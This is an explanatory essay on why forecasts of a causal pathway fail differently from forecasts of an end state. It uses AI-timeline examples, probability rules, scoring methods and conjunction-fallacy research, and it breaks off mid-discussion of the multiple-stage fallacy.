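# Why forecasts of a causal pathway fail differently from forecasts of an end state

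## Pathway forecasts, endpoint forecasts and the arithmetic that relates them

A pathway forecast is a prediction that an outcome will come about through a stated series of causes. An endpoint forecast is a prediction that an outcome will occur, often by a given date, whatever its causes. "Brain scans will allow a simulated brain, and the simulation will give us AI" is a pathway forecast. "Machines will match human intelligence by 2029" is an endpoint forecast. One person can hold both, but different events would prove each one wrong. If nobody ever manages a good enough brain scan, the pathway forecast is wrong, but the endpoint forecast may still come true.

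Writers on forecasting disagree about whether pathway or endpoint forecasts deserve more trust. Some warn that a detailed chain of events seems more likely than it is, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Others warn that multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make an outcome look too unlikely. A third group holds that end states are easier to predict than the routes to them, and a fourth that writing out a route improves a forecaster's judgement even if events take a different one. Seeing where these views conflict requires some elementary probability.

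### Timelines, scenarios and plans

The brain-scan chain is technically called whole brain emulation, which means running a computer model of a particular brain, built from a detailed scan of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the steps in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014). Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices through an array of microscopes. Software would extract a map of the neural connections. Engineers would combine the map with models of how each type of neuron works, and run the result on a large enough supercomputer.

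Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used this chain as an example when they sorted predictions about AI into types. They count as a prediction anything that constrains what a person expects of the future, which lets in a good deal more than dated prophecies. Their types are:

- Timelines and outcome predictions, which give the date of a milestone. Their example is Alan Turing's prediction of 1950 that by 2000 an AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.
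- Scenarios, which are conditional: should human-level AI turn out to be cheap and easily copied, mass unemployment will follow.
- Plans, also conditional: if someone decides to carry out the plan, they will reach the goal. "Scan a human brain and simulate the scan on a computer" is the example here.
- Issues and metastatements, a mixed class that takes in claims of impossibility and general remarks about the field, such as the claim that AI must wait for a new understanding of epistemology.

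Two years later, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) restated the four types and counted every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction.

Timelines are endpoint forecasts under another name. Plans are close to pathway forecasts but stop one step short, because a plan can be perfectly sound and never happen. Suppose that brain emulation would work with probability 0.9 if somebody paid for it, and that the chance of anybody paying is 0.2. The plan is excellent and the pathway forecast has a probability of only 0.18. Anyone who turns a plan into a forecast has to add the decision to attempt it as a link, meaning one step in the predicted causal chain. A scenario in Armstrong and Sotala's sense is a single link considered alone. (Most people use "scenario" more loosely, for a whole narrative of the future.)

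The paper also separates predictions by method, which partly matches the division between pathway and endpoint forecasts. A causal model predicts what the facts of a situation will produce. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining what drives it, as people do with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Pathway forecasts need some sort of causal model, but a forecaster can predict an endpoint by extending a trend, without knowing how the world will get there.

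### The probability of a chain and the probability of its end

Write P(B|A) for the conditional probability of B given A. Of all the ways the future could go in which A happens, it is the share in which B happens too:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the probability that both happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

Now treat "A and B" as one event and apply the same step to a third event, C. The result is the chain rule for three links:

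P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Let A be a sufficiently detailed brain scan, B a working simulation made from the scan, and C the arrival of human-level AI through that simulation. If we assign invented probabilities of 0.7 to A, 0.6 to B given A, and 0.5 to C given both, the probability of the whole pathway is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. Each step has at least an even chance, but the pathway will probably fail. The second and third probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps. The 0.6 is the chance of a working simulation in a world that already has the scan, which may be much higher than the chance estimated today, when the scan is still uncertain.

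The endpoint needs one more rule. Human-level AI can arrive in two ways that exclude each other: the chain delivers it, or the chain fails and something else delivers it. The probabilities of exclusive events add up, so

P(end state) = P(chain) × P(end state|chain) + P(no chain) × P(end state|no chain)

This is the law of total probability. A completed chain includes the end state as its last link, so P(end state|chain) is 1. A route is any causal chain that could lead to the end state, whether or not a forecaster has named it. Suppose that other routes deliver human-level AI half the time when the brain-scan route fails. Then the endpoint forecast is 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.5 = 0.605. A forecaster with these beliefs should call human-level AI likely even though the brain-scan story is unlikely.

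News about the chain and news about its rivals affect the two forecasts very differently:

| What the forecaster learns | Pathway | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.21 | 0.605 |
| The scan proves impossible | 0 | 0.50 |
| The scan succeeds | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Other routes would work only one time in ten | 0.21 | 0.289 |

If the first link breaks, the pathway's probability falls to zero, but the endpoint's falls by only about a tenth of a point. In general, if other routes succeed with probability q when the chain fails, any change in the chain's probability changes the endpoint's by only (1 − q) times as much. The two forecasts are identical when q is zero, because the chain is then the only route to the goal, and the chain hardly matters when q is near 1. So a pathway forecaster goes wrong by misjudging a link, while an endpoint forecaster goes wrong mostly by misjudging q, which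 is hard to estimate because it has to cover routes that nobody has thought of.

The example assumes that q stays at 0.5 however the chain breaks, but real routes are seldom so independent. Bostrom expected that work on emulation would probably spill over into "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows the brain's principles without copying a particular brain, before emulation succeeded. If so, a chain that breaks at its last link would still produce scans and models that help a rival route, and q should be higher. If a collapse in research funding broke the first link, it would also set back every rival route, and the probability of the endpoint would fall well below 0.5.

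These rules apply to any forecaster on any subject. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes the three-link chain rule and the law of total probability in a set of ten tests for AI systems that make forecasts. Another of the tests is that if one statement implies another, it cannot be the more probable of the two. Completing the brain-scan chain implies that human-level AI exists, so nobody can coherently rate the pathway as more probable than the endpoint. Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell a bet that pays a dollar if the pathway comes true for 30 cents, and one that pays a dollar if the endpoint does for 25. A trader sells the forecaster the pathway bet, buys the endpoint bet and gains 5 cents. The trader keeps the 5 cents if the chain comes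 true, because the two payouts cancel, and also if human-level AI never arrives, because neither bet pays. If it arrives some other way, only the endpoint bet pays, and the trader gains another dollar.

Following the rules of probability goes along with accuracy but does not produce it. For some checks on conditional probability, Paleka and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between a system's consistency and its accuracy. Yet when they adjusted a system's answers to remove the inconsistencies, its forecasts got no better. In a related test, *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) asked seven newer models for a probability directly and then, in separate calls, for the component probabilities needed to calculate it using the law of total probability. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated probabilities differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Some of the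 other models had inconsistencies that rewording the question did not remove. Two of the models had especially wide gaps on claims made up of several linked sub-claims, the closest thing in the test to a causal chain. On these claims, some models tended to give the whole claim a higher probability than its parts implied, and another tended to give it a lower one.

### Right end, wrong route

Once the future has arrived, a reviewer can ask whether the end state occurred and whether it came by the predicted route. The invented numbers fill the table like this:

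| | End state occurs | End state does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Route as predicted | 0.21 | Empty (0) |
| Route not as predicted | 0.395 | 0.395 |

The top right cell is logically empty, because the end state is the last link of the chain and the whole route cannot come true without it. A world with a detailed scan and a running simulation but no human-level AI belongs in the bottom row, because the last link failed. A case like this seems to fit the top right cell, as "right route, wrong end", only if someone describes the route loosely and leaves that link off.

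The bottom left cell, where AI arrives but not through brain scans, is nearly twice as large as the one above it. If AI arrives, the probability that the predicted route was right is 0.21 / 0.605, or about 35 percent. That is up from the forecaster's initial 21 percent, so a correct endpoint is only weak evidence for the predicted route. A reviewer who marks the whole forecast as a failure because the route was wrong will reject a correct endpoint half the time.

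### Dates: adding up the links, racing the routes

The discussion so far has left out timing. If each link in a chain has to wait for the one before, the chain takes the sum of its links' times. The endpoint arrives as soon as any one route is complete. These two times behave differently, and both can surprise people who reason from the most likely case.

A pathway might have three independent links, each with a median duration of 3 years, meaning it is equally likely to take more or less than that. The durations can be modeled with a lognormal distribution, a common choice for times and costs because it cannot go below zero and has a long tail on the high side. If its spread parameter, sigma, is 0.7, each link has about a two-in-three chance of taking between 1.5 and 6 years. The most likely duration of a link, the mode, is the median multiplied by e^(−sigma²), which is 3 × e^(−0.49), or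 about 1.84 years. The three modes add up to about 5.5 years.

The median total is about 10.5 years, and the chance of finishing within 5.5 is only around 6 percent. Adding up the medians gives 9 years, which is still too early, because a link can finish at most three years before its median but can overrun it by ten, so early finishes do not cancel out delays. The most likely total is also later than 5.5 years, somewhere between 8 and 9.

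Cost estimators know this problem well. In *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimates the cost of a programme to buy 32 drones. The most likely costs of the parts add up to $2.47 billion. Software has the most lopsided range, from about $3 million below its most likely cost of about $35.5 million per aircraft to about $17 million above it. When GAO drew a random cost for each part from its range, thousands of times, the median total was $2.61 billion, and the chance of staying within $2.47 billion was about 15 percent.

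Adding up the most likely durations of a pathway's steps will put the pathway too early, but a forecaster who studies only one route will tend to put the endpoint too late, even if they date that route perfectly. Suppose that a second route to human-level AI is independent of the brain-scan chain and has the same spread of finishing times, and that both are sure to finish eventually. After 10.5 years each has an even chance of being unfinished, so the chance that neither has arrived is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. The median time to the first arrival drops to about 8 years, and a third such route lowers it to about 7. Routes that draw on the same chips and money are not independent, so adding them shortens the time by less. Someone who makes both mistakes may still get a respectable endpoint date by luck, because the errors work in opposite directions.

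A pathway forecast can also fail because another path reaches the end state first. Bostrom's article lists several paths to machine intelligence and adds that nobody knows which will succeed first. A laboratory might complete every link in the emulation chain ten years after another method had produced human-level AI. The chain would then be technically correct but false as a forecast of how human-level AI would arrive.

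None of this applies when all the parallel paths have to finish. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the standard example, a building that needs both its electrical and its plumbing tests before it can open. If each test has a 60 percent chance of being on time, the building has a 36 percent chance of opening on time, and a third required test with the same odds lowers that to 22 percent. If only one path has to finish, two paths at 60 percent give an 84 percent chance. A forecast can contain both structures. Human-level AI needs only one successful route, but the simulation link within the emulation route needs the map, the neuron models and the supercomputer, so it can't be completed until the slowest of the three is ready.

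### The modal scenario and the median

A modal scenario is a story whose writers choose the most likely next step at each point. The median forecast is the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened. Suppose every month brings a 10 percent chance of a serious disruption, such as a war or a trade embargo. Each month is most likely to be quiet, so a modal scenario covering thirty months has no disruptions, yet the chance of thirty quiet months in a row is 0.9 to the thirtieth power, or about 4 percent. Disruptions can also speed up the event, but for the reason already given, they can delay it by more.

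The confusion has had public consequences in the case of AI 2027, a detailed narrative of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. Its co-author Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the timeline was close to the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the writing began. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, though the team still thought the scenario's year was one of the most likely, or close to it. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by another member of the team, his median moved from 2027 to 2028, and other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The scenario therefore runs faster than most of the team expected, despite being set in or near their most likely year,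 and the post suggests treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

Several newspapers, including The Guardian and The Independent, later missed this when they compared the output of the group's new model with the old modal year. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project called the comparison wrong but "tricky", since it had not reported its old medians very prominently. It distinguished three figures: the modal year, the median arrival date, and the date a model gives when every input is at its median. That last date can differ a good deal from the median of many simulated runs, for much the same reason that 9 years differs from 10.5 in the lognormal example. The group's forecasts had in fact lengthened, with Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moving from 2028 to December 2030 by January 2026. They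 have since shortened again. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) reports that by November the group was estimating that an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs ever better AI, would start in 2027.

### Scoring the two kinds

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), then averaging over all the forecasts. Brier added the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are always certain and wrong. Most people now count only the event itself, which halves every score, so always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25.

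Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 days out of 10. A forecaster who can't tell which days will be rainy does best by forecasting 0.3 every day. That scores 0.42 on Brier's original scale, where lower is better, while forecasting 0.2 every day scores 0.44. Forecasting only 0 or 1 doesn't improve the score unless the forecaster has the skill to tell rainy days from dry ones.

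Brier scores can mislead when comparing pathway forecasts with endpoint forecasts. A forecaster whose probability p is exactly right should expect a score of p × (1 − p) on the modern scale, where lower is better. This is 0.166 for the brain-scan pathway, at a probability of 0.21, and 0.239 for the endpoint, at 0.605. Both probabilities are exactly right, but the pathway forecast scores better because an unlikely story is easy to dismiss. If the forecaster instead asserts each forecast outright, as most people do in print, the expected scores become 0.79 for the pathway and 0.395 for the endpoint, so the pathway forecast scores worse. A fair comparison has to allow for how hard each question was and whether the forecaster gave a probability.

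Forecasters often do not state probabilities. To compare 95 AI timelines, Armstrong had to reduce each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which the predictor gave a 50 percent chance, or the median date where several experts had answered. He used his own judgement to assign a year to phrases such as "during this century". This procedure makes the dates comparable, but it cannot supply the missing probabilities.

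An endpoint forecast also needs an end state that people can recognise. Armstrong and Sotala take as stated the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. They contrast it with another author's prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, where a reader must first work out what would count as one. Forecasts of AGI have the same problem. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, notes that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems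 still lack essential faculties. A person who had given AGI by 2026 a probability of 0.605 would score 0.156 under a generous definition and 0.366 under a strict one.

Naming a test makes a forecast easier to score but doesn't guarantee a clear result. Forecasters on the site Metaculus predicted when the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test competition, would award its silver medal to a machine (*When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, 2021). Their median was July 2031. Metaculus closed the question as "Ambiguous", so no forecast was scored as right or wrong.

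Lifland describes the temptation to be vague, since vague statements are more likely to come true, but he says that working things out in detail gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even unlikely ones. Pathway forecasts have an advantage because a reviewer can check the early links long before the end state is due. Armstrong and Sotala single out whole brain emulation as a method that makes testable predictions along the way. The last link can still be vague, however, because "the simulation will give us AI" is no clearer than "AI will arrive". A vague end state makes the final outcome hard to score for both kinds of forecast.

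## The view that a detailed chain of events seems likelier than it is

A chain of events can never be more probable than its last link, yet people often judge it to be. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the conjunction fallacy, and most warnings against detailed stories about the future go back to their experiments. The best known is about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent chose it. When the two statements were part of a list of eight, doctoral students in decision science made the mistake about as often as undergraduates.

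### The forecasters in Istanbul

Tversky and Kahneman also questioned 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts from companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that this suspension would also occur, both in 1983. Participants answered on a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more.

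The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the suspension together. These are geometric means, which suit answers that differ by factors of ten or more. The second group gave the combined event more than three times the probability, even though it could happen in fewer ways. An invasion of Poland supplies a reason for the suspension, which otherwise seems unexplained.

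The forecasters also judged the chance of a 30 percent drop in American oil consumption in 1983. They estimated 0.22 percent for the drop alone and 0.36 percent when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the gap was smaller here because a big fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. They had found the same pattern among 245 students in British Columbia that April. The students gave a 2.2 percent chance to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but 3.1 percent to a California earthquake that would cause such a flood.

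### How a cause makes its effect more believable

Another question concerned a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men in British Columbia. Of 115 students, 58 percent thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. Tversky and Kahneman then changed the question so that the man over 55 was Mr G., also picked at random from the survey. The probability of each part was unchanged, but only 29 percent mistakenly rated the combination as more probable than the heart attack alone. The connection between age and heart attacks had made the combination seem more likely.

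Adding a motive can also make an act seem likelier. Students read about a Mr P., a meek importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the likelihood of several possible findings from a police investigation of him. 23 percent ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict. That rose to 50 percent when the finding was that he had killed the employee to stop them from talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman say a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind until someone mentions it.

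A combination of events can even seem more likely than either event alone. Tversky and Kahneman told 96 Stanford students about Peter, a college runner whose best time for the mile was 4:06, and asked them to rank several predictions for his next race. These included a second half-mile under 1:55, a whole mile under 4 minutes, and both together. Almost half ranked the combination above both of its parts. They can't have been averaging the two probabilities, because an average can't be higher than both.

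The proposed explanation is that people judge how well an outcome fits their picture of a situation instead of how often it would happen. Even in simple cases, the outcome that seems more typical can be less common. Most of one group of Stanford students thought it more typical of a female student there to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds than over 135, while most of another group correctly judged that more female students there would weigh over 135.

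When one event causes another, the likely mistake is to shift the estimate for the whole chain towards the probability of the effect given the cause, P(B|A). Tversky and Kahneman checked whether people were simply answering the wrong question. In another version of the heart-attack problem, students who made the error estimated, on average, that 45 percent of all the men surveyed were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A separate group, asked what share of the men over 55 had had one, gave 59 percent. The first group had not just substituted the conditional probability, but Tversky and Kahneman think that probability raised their estimates. In the brain-scan example, a reader may feel that a good enough scan would probably give a working simulation, and apply that confidence to the scan and the simulation together. With the invented figures used earlier, their estimate would move from 0.42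 towards 0.6.

### "All of these" and "any of these"

People can overestimate the probability of a chain of events without breaking the conjunction rule. Maya Bar-Hillel showed this in 1973 with bets on coloured marbles. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90 percent red than on drawing red once from a bag that was half red. The single draw was the better bet, because the chance of seven reds is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. But people preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, which wins about 52 percent of the time. John Cohen and colleagues had also found, in 1972, that people overestimate the chance that the events in a series will all happen.

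Tversky and Kahneman drew on Bar-Hillel's result when they warned against using scenarios as the main way to judge probabilities. If a plan is equally likely to succeed or fail, imagining its steps will make success look likelier, because each step is likely, while each of the many ways to fail looks unlikely.

An end state can also come about through any of several routes, even if each is unlikely. If seven independent routes to human-level AI each had a 10 percent chance of success, there would be a 52 percent chance that at least one succeeded, though a forecaster could study each route and find none convincing. Bar-Hillel's bets suggest that people will intuitively overestimate the likelihood of the chain and underestimate that of the end state.

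Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019) propose, in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*, that most people start from the probability of a single component, the less likely one for "and" and the more likely one for "or", and then adjust it up or down more or less at random. This would explain both errors. They argue that the result is close enough to the right answer for everyday purposes. That is plausible for the pairs of events they studied, but the approximation should get worse as chains grow. For a chain of seven independent links, each 90 percent likely, a person would start from 90 percent, while the probability of the whole chain is about 48 percent.

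### Burdensome details

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, applied the Istanbul result to futurism in *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one of the two questions, so none could have avoided the error by comparing them. Yudkowsky concludes that the word "and" should have alarmed those who saw the two-part prediction, and that they should have cut its probability by at least a factor of four. He adds that it might also have helped to read the shorter question as asking about a break in relations for any reason, rather than for no reason.

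In a 1981 experiment, 68 percent of people thought that President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut federal support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. To stop a plausible detail from making up for an implausible one in this way, Yudkowsky suggests counting improbability in bits, where each bit halves the probability. If the cut has a probability of 1/2 (1 bit) and the support for unwed mothers has a probability of 1/16 (4 bits), then both together have a probability of 1/32 (5 bits). Adding bits is the same as multiplying probabilities, so if the two policies are connected, the second probability has to be conditional on the first policy.

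Yudkowsky advises readers of futurist stories to ask how the author knows each detail. If a story has China rejecting an agreement to control nanotechnology, and an arms race following, readers should ask how the author knows the country would be China. People also tend to treat evidence for one part of a story as evidence for the rest. Yudkowsky once argued with someone who was taken with the theory that universes replicate because advanced civilisations manufacture black holes. Evidence that universes replicate is not evidence that black holes cause the replication or that civilisations make the black holes. Similarly, better microscopes make the first link of the brain-scan chain more likely but help little in judging whether a simulated brain would lead to human-level AI.

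The factor of four is harder to defend because a fixed discount will be too harsh on some stories and too mild on others. The two Istanbul estimates for the break in relations differ by a factor of 3.4, but those for oil differ by only 1.6 and those for the flood by 1.4. These ratios are the smallest corrections that would make each pair of estimates consistent. If half of all breaks in relations involved an invasion of Poland, the pathway would be half as likely as the endpoint, and the correction would have to be 6.7.

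### Do people misread the question?

Many critics think the experiments reveal more about language than about reasoning. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of these supposed errors do not violate probability theory, and that researchers had ignored the distinction between single cases and relative frequencies. Some statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events. On that view, nobody should assign a probability to the arrival of human-level AI either, so the objection applies equally to pathway and endpoint forecasts that use probabilities.

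People may break the conjunction rule because they do not take "probable" in its mathematical sense. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the rule. The students then had to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person who spoke little German, and only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked another 20 students how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers, nobody broke the rule. In a further group, 3 of 23 did. But when a question mentioned the 200 women and still asked for a "probability", 16 of 24 people broke the rule.

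Tversky and Kahneman had already found that people make fewer errors when asked for counts instead of percentages. The error rate fell from 65 to 25 percent when the question was about heart attacks among 100 men, and to 11 percent when people also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought that picturing individual men made it easier to see that one group lies inside the other.

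In all of these frequency experiments each person judged both the single event and the combination. A reader of a forecast normally gets one story with nothing beside it, as the forecasters in Istanbul did. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tested frequency wording under those conditions. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about what would happen, and Mellers acted as arbiter. Separate groups estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a single description. Hertwig suspected that people could take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, as they would with "friends and colleagues", so the team also tried "bank tellers and are feminists". Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the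 test with 1,032 people online. The average estimates, out of 100, were:

| Version | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With one other category to estimate | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| With no other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| With five other categories, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021 replication, no other category | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Frequency wording did not eliminate the effect when each person saw only one description. The clearer phrase eliminated it in one of the three original experiments, but not in a much larger replication of that experiment. Hertwig's explanation based on the word "and" therefore does not account well for the Linda results. Chandrashekar and colleagues did not find the effect with a second character, James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family. People estimated that 18.4 out of 100 men like him were Republicans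 and that 15.2 were both Republicans and artists, correctly giving the combination the lower number. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had designed their problems to provoke errors, so their results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary forecasts contain such errors.

Other researchers have tried to rule out misunderstandings more directly. Katya Tentori's review, *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, describes experiments in which people bet real money and were told that a bet on two events won only if both happened. Others added "bank teller and not a feminist" to the list of answers so that nobody would read "bank teller" that way. The error became less common, but most participants still made it.

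The Istanbul forecasters gave percentages, so they were probably not rating how good a story it was. Some may have misread the question and estimated how likely a break would be if Russia did invade Poland. The average of 0.47 percent would be strangely low if most had done this, but a few high answers of this kind could have pulled it up.

### Evidential support and random noise

Researchers who accept that the error is real still disagree about its cause. Tentori argues in her review that people respond to how strongly the evidence supports a detail rather than to how probable the detail is. Evidence supports a detail if it makes the detail more probable than it was before. Well-supported details are usually also probable, so Tentori and her colleagues looked for cases in which the better-supported detail was the less probable one. They told people that O. has a degree in violin performance,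 and asked which was most probable: that O. is an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. People thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, but the degree is evidence only for the lessons. Of those who wrongly chose a combination, 83 percent chose the one with the music lessons.

Crupi and colleagues (2018) gave 82 experienced internists the case of a man with chronic anaemia whose red blood cells were of normal average size. Thalassaemia trait, an inherited condition, typically makes the cells small, and alcoholism typically makes them large, so the blood test counts against either condition alone but could be explained by the two together. About half of the doctors rated the combination as more probable than thalassaemia and also more probable than alcoholism. They were right that the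 combination fitted the evidence, but it cannot be more probable than either of the conditions it includes. A forecast whose steps neatly explain the present may seem more probable than it is for the same reason.

Chung, Dorst and colleagues (2025), in *The conjunction fallacy*, point out a flaw in Tentori's experiments. The details that the evidence supported were also more relevant to the conversation. It is more natural to mention music lessons than an umbrella when describing a violinist, so relevance, instead of evidential support, could explain the result.

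Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, give a very different explanation, in which people follow probability theory but make random mistakes. Suppose that someone judges how probable an event is by counting the remembered episodes in which it happened, and misreads each episode with probability d. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate will be

(1 − 2d) × P + d

With d at 0.05, the average estimate is 0.239 for a true probability of 0.21 and 0.595 for a true probability of 0.605. The brain-scan pathway would look slightly too likely and the endpoint slightly too unlikely, even without the influence of a story. Individual estimates also vary around these averages, so a combination that is nearly as probable as one of its parts will sometimes get a higher estimate than that part.

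Costello and Watts's evidence comes from a sum in which the errors in people's estimates should cancel. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always zero. People's estimates of the four terms are each biased, but in two experiments the sum was close to zero on average. Costello and Watts argue that people who relied on rules of thumb would have no reason to give estimates that cancel in this way.

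Noise does not easily explain the umbrella result, however. Nearly everyone owns an umbrella, so "mountaineer with an umbrella" is almost as probable as "mountaineer", and random errors should put it ahead of "mountaineer" more often than they do the version with music lessons. In fact, the music lessons version came out ahead more often. The model also assumes the same error rate for every kind of event, so the broader event should still get the higher estimate on average. This doesn't explain why forecasters gave a higher average estimate to the invasion and the break together than to the break alone, unless combinations are noisier than single events. By the same law that makes the sum zero, the drop in probability from the less likely event to "both" must equal the rise from the more likely event to "either". Noise could weaken that match, but Fisk and colleagues found in two studies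 that the drop and the rise were unrelated. It is fair to conclude that noise contributes to the error but cannot account for the cases with a strong causal story.

### Which of the two estimates is wrong?

If a forecaster gives a 0.47 percent chance to the invasion and the break together, and 0.14 percent to the break alone, at least one figure is wrong, but the inconsistency does not show which. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people may overrate events that fit the story, underrate those that don't, or do both, and that there was no satisfactory way to reconcile such estimates. The outcome does not show which figure was wrong either, because neither the invasion nor the break took place in 1983, and both groups had been almost certain that neither would.

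Some evidence suggests that the shorter question can be the one people get wrong. Hertwig noticed that in his work with Mellers and colleagues, estimates for "bank tellers" fell from 21.4 to 14.3 when people had five other categories to consider, while those for "bank tellers and are feminists" barely changed. The students came from different universities, so the extra categories may not be the only reason. The murder case is consistent with this. A motive had the most effect when people had not thought of it themselves, and anyone who had overlooked a plausible motive may well have underestimated how likely the murder was.

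To correct the Istanbul estimates, a forecaster needs to know what share of all possible breaks in relations would follow an invasion of Poland. Suppose that it is a quarter. The estimates can then be made consistent in two ways:

| Estimate the forecaster keeps | Invasion and break | Break for any reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion and break, 0.47% | 0.47% | 1.88% |
| Break alone, 0.14% | 0.035% | 0.14% |

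Both rows are consistent with the rules of probability, but they differ by a factor of more than 13. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the story, such as how often rival powers have broken off relations in past crises. Applying Yudkowsky's discount means assuming that the pathway estimate is too high, while following his advice to think of a break "for any reason" would tend to raise the endpoint estimate. A forecaster may need to lower the pathway estimate and raise the endpoint estimate.

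Greatly lowering the probability of one chain may have little effect on the probability of the endpoint. Cutting the brain-scan pathway from 0.21 to about 0.05 lowers the probability of human-level AI only from 0.605 to 0.526. If the forecaster had also overlooked some of the other routes, and all the routes besides brain scanning together had a 60 percent chance of working instead of 50, the probability of human-level AI would rise to 0.62, slightly higher than before the cut.

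## The view that multiplying the links makes an outcome look too unlikely

Multiplying the probabilities of the links is the usual way to correct for the conjunction fallacy, but a forecaster can overdo it. Yudkowsky, who had told readers of futurist stories to be alarmed by the word "and", described the opposite error in a 2016 Facebook post and called it the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a small number. Yudkowsky objects that anyone can do this to almost any event, including events that go on to happen.

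### Six stages for Donald Trump

Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's encyclopedia article *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver named six stages that Trump would have to survive: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at best an even chance at each, and six even chances multiply to about 1.6 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had survived the first four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at about 75 percent, while Silver's figures for the remaining two stages implied 25 percent.

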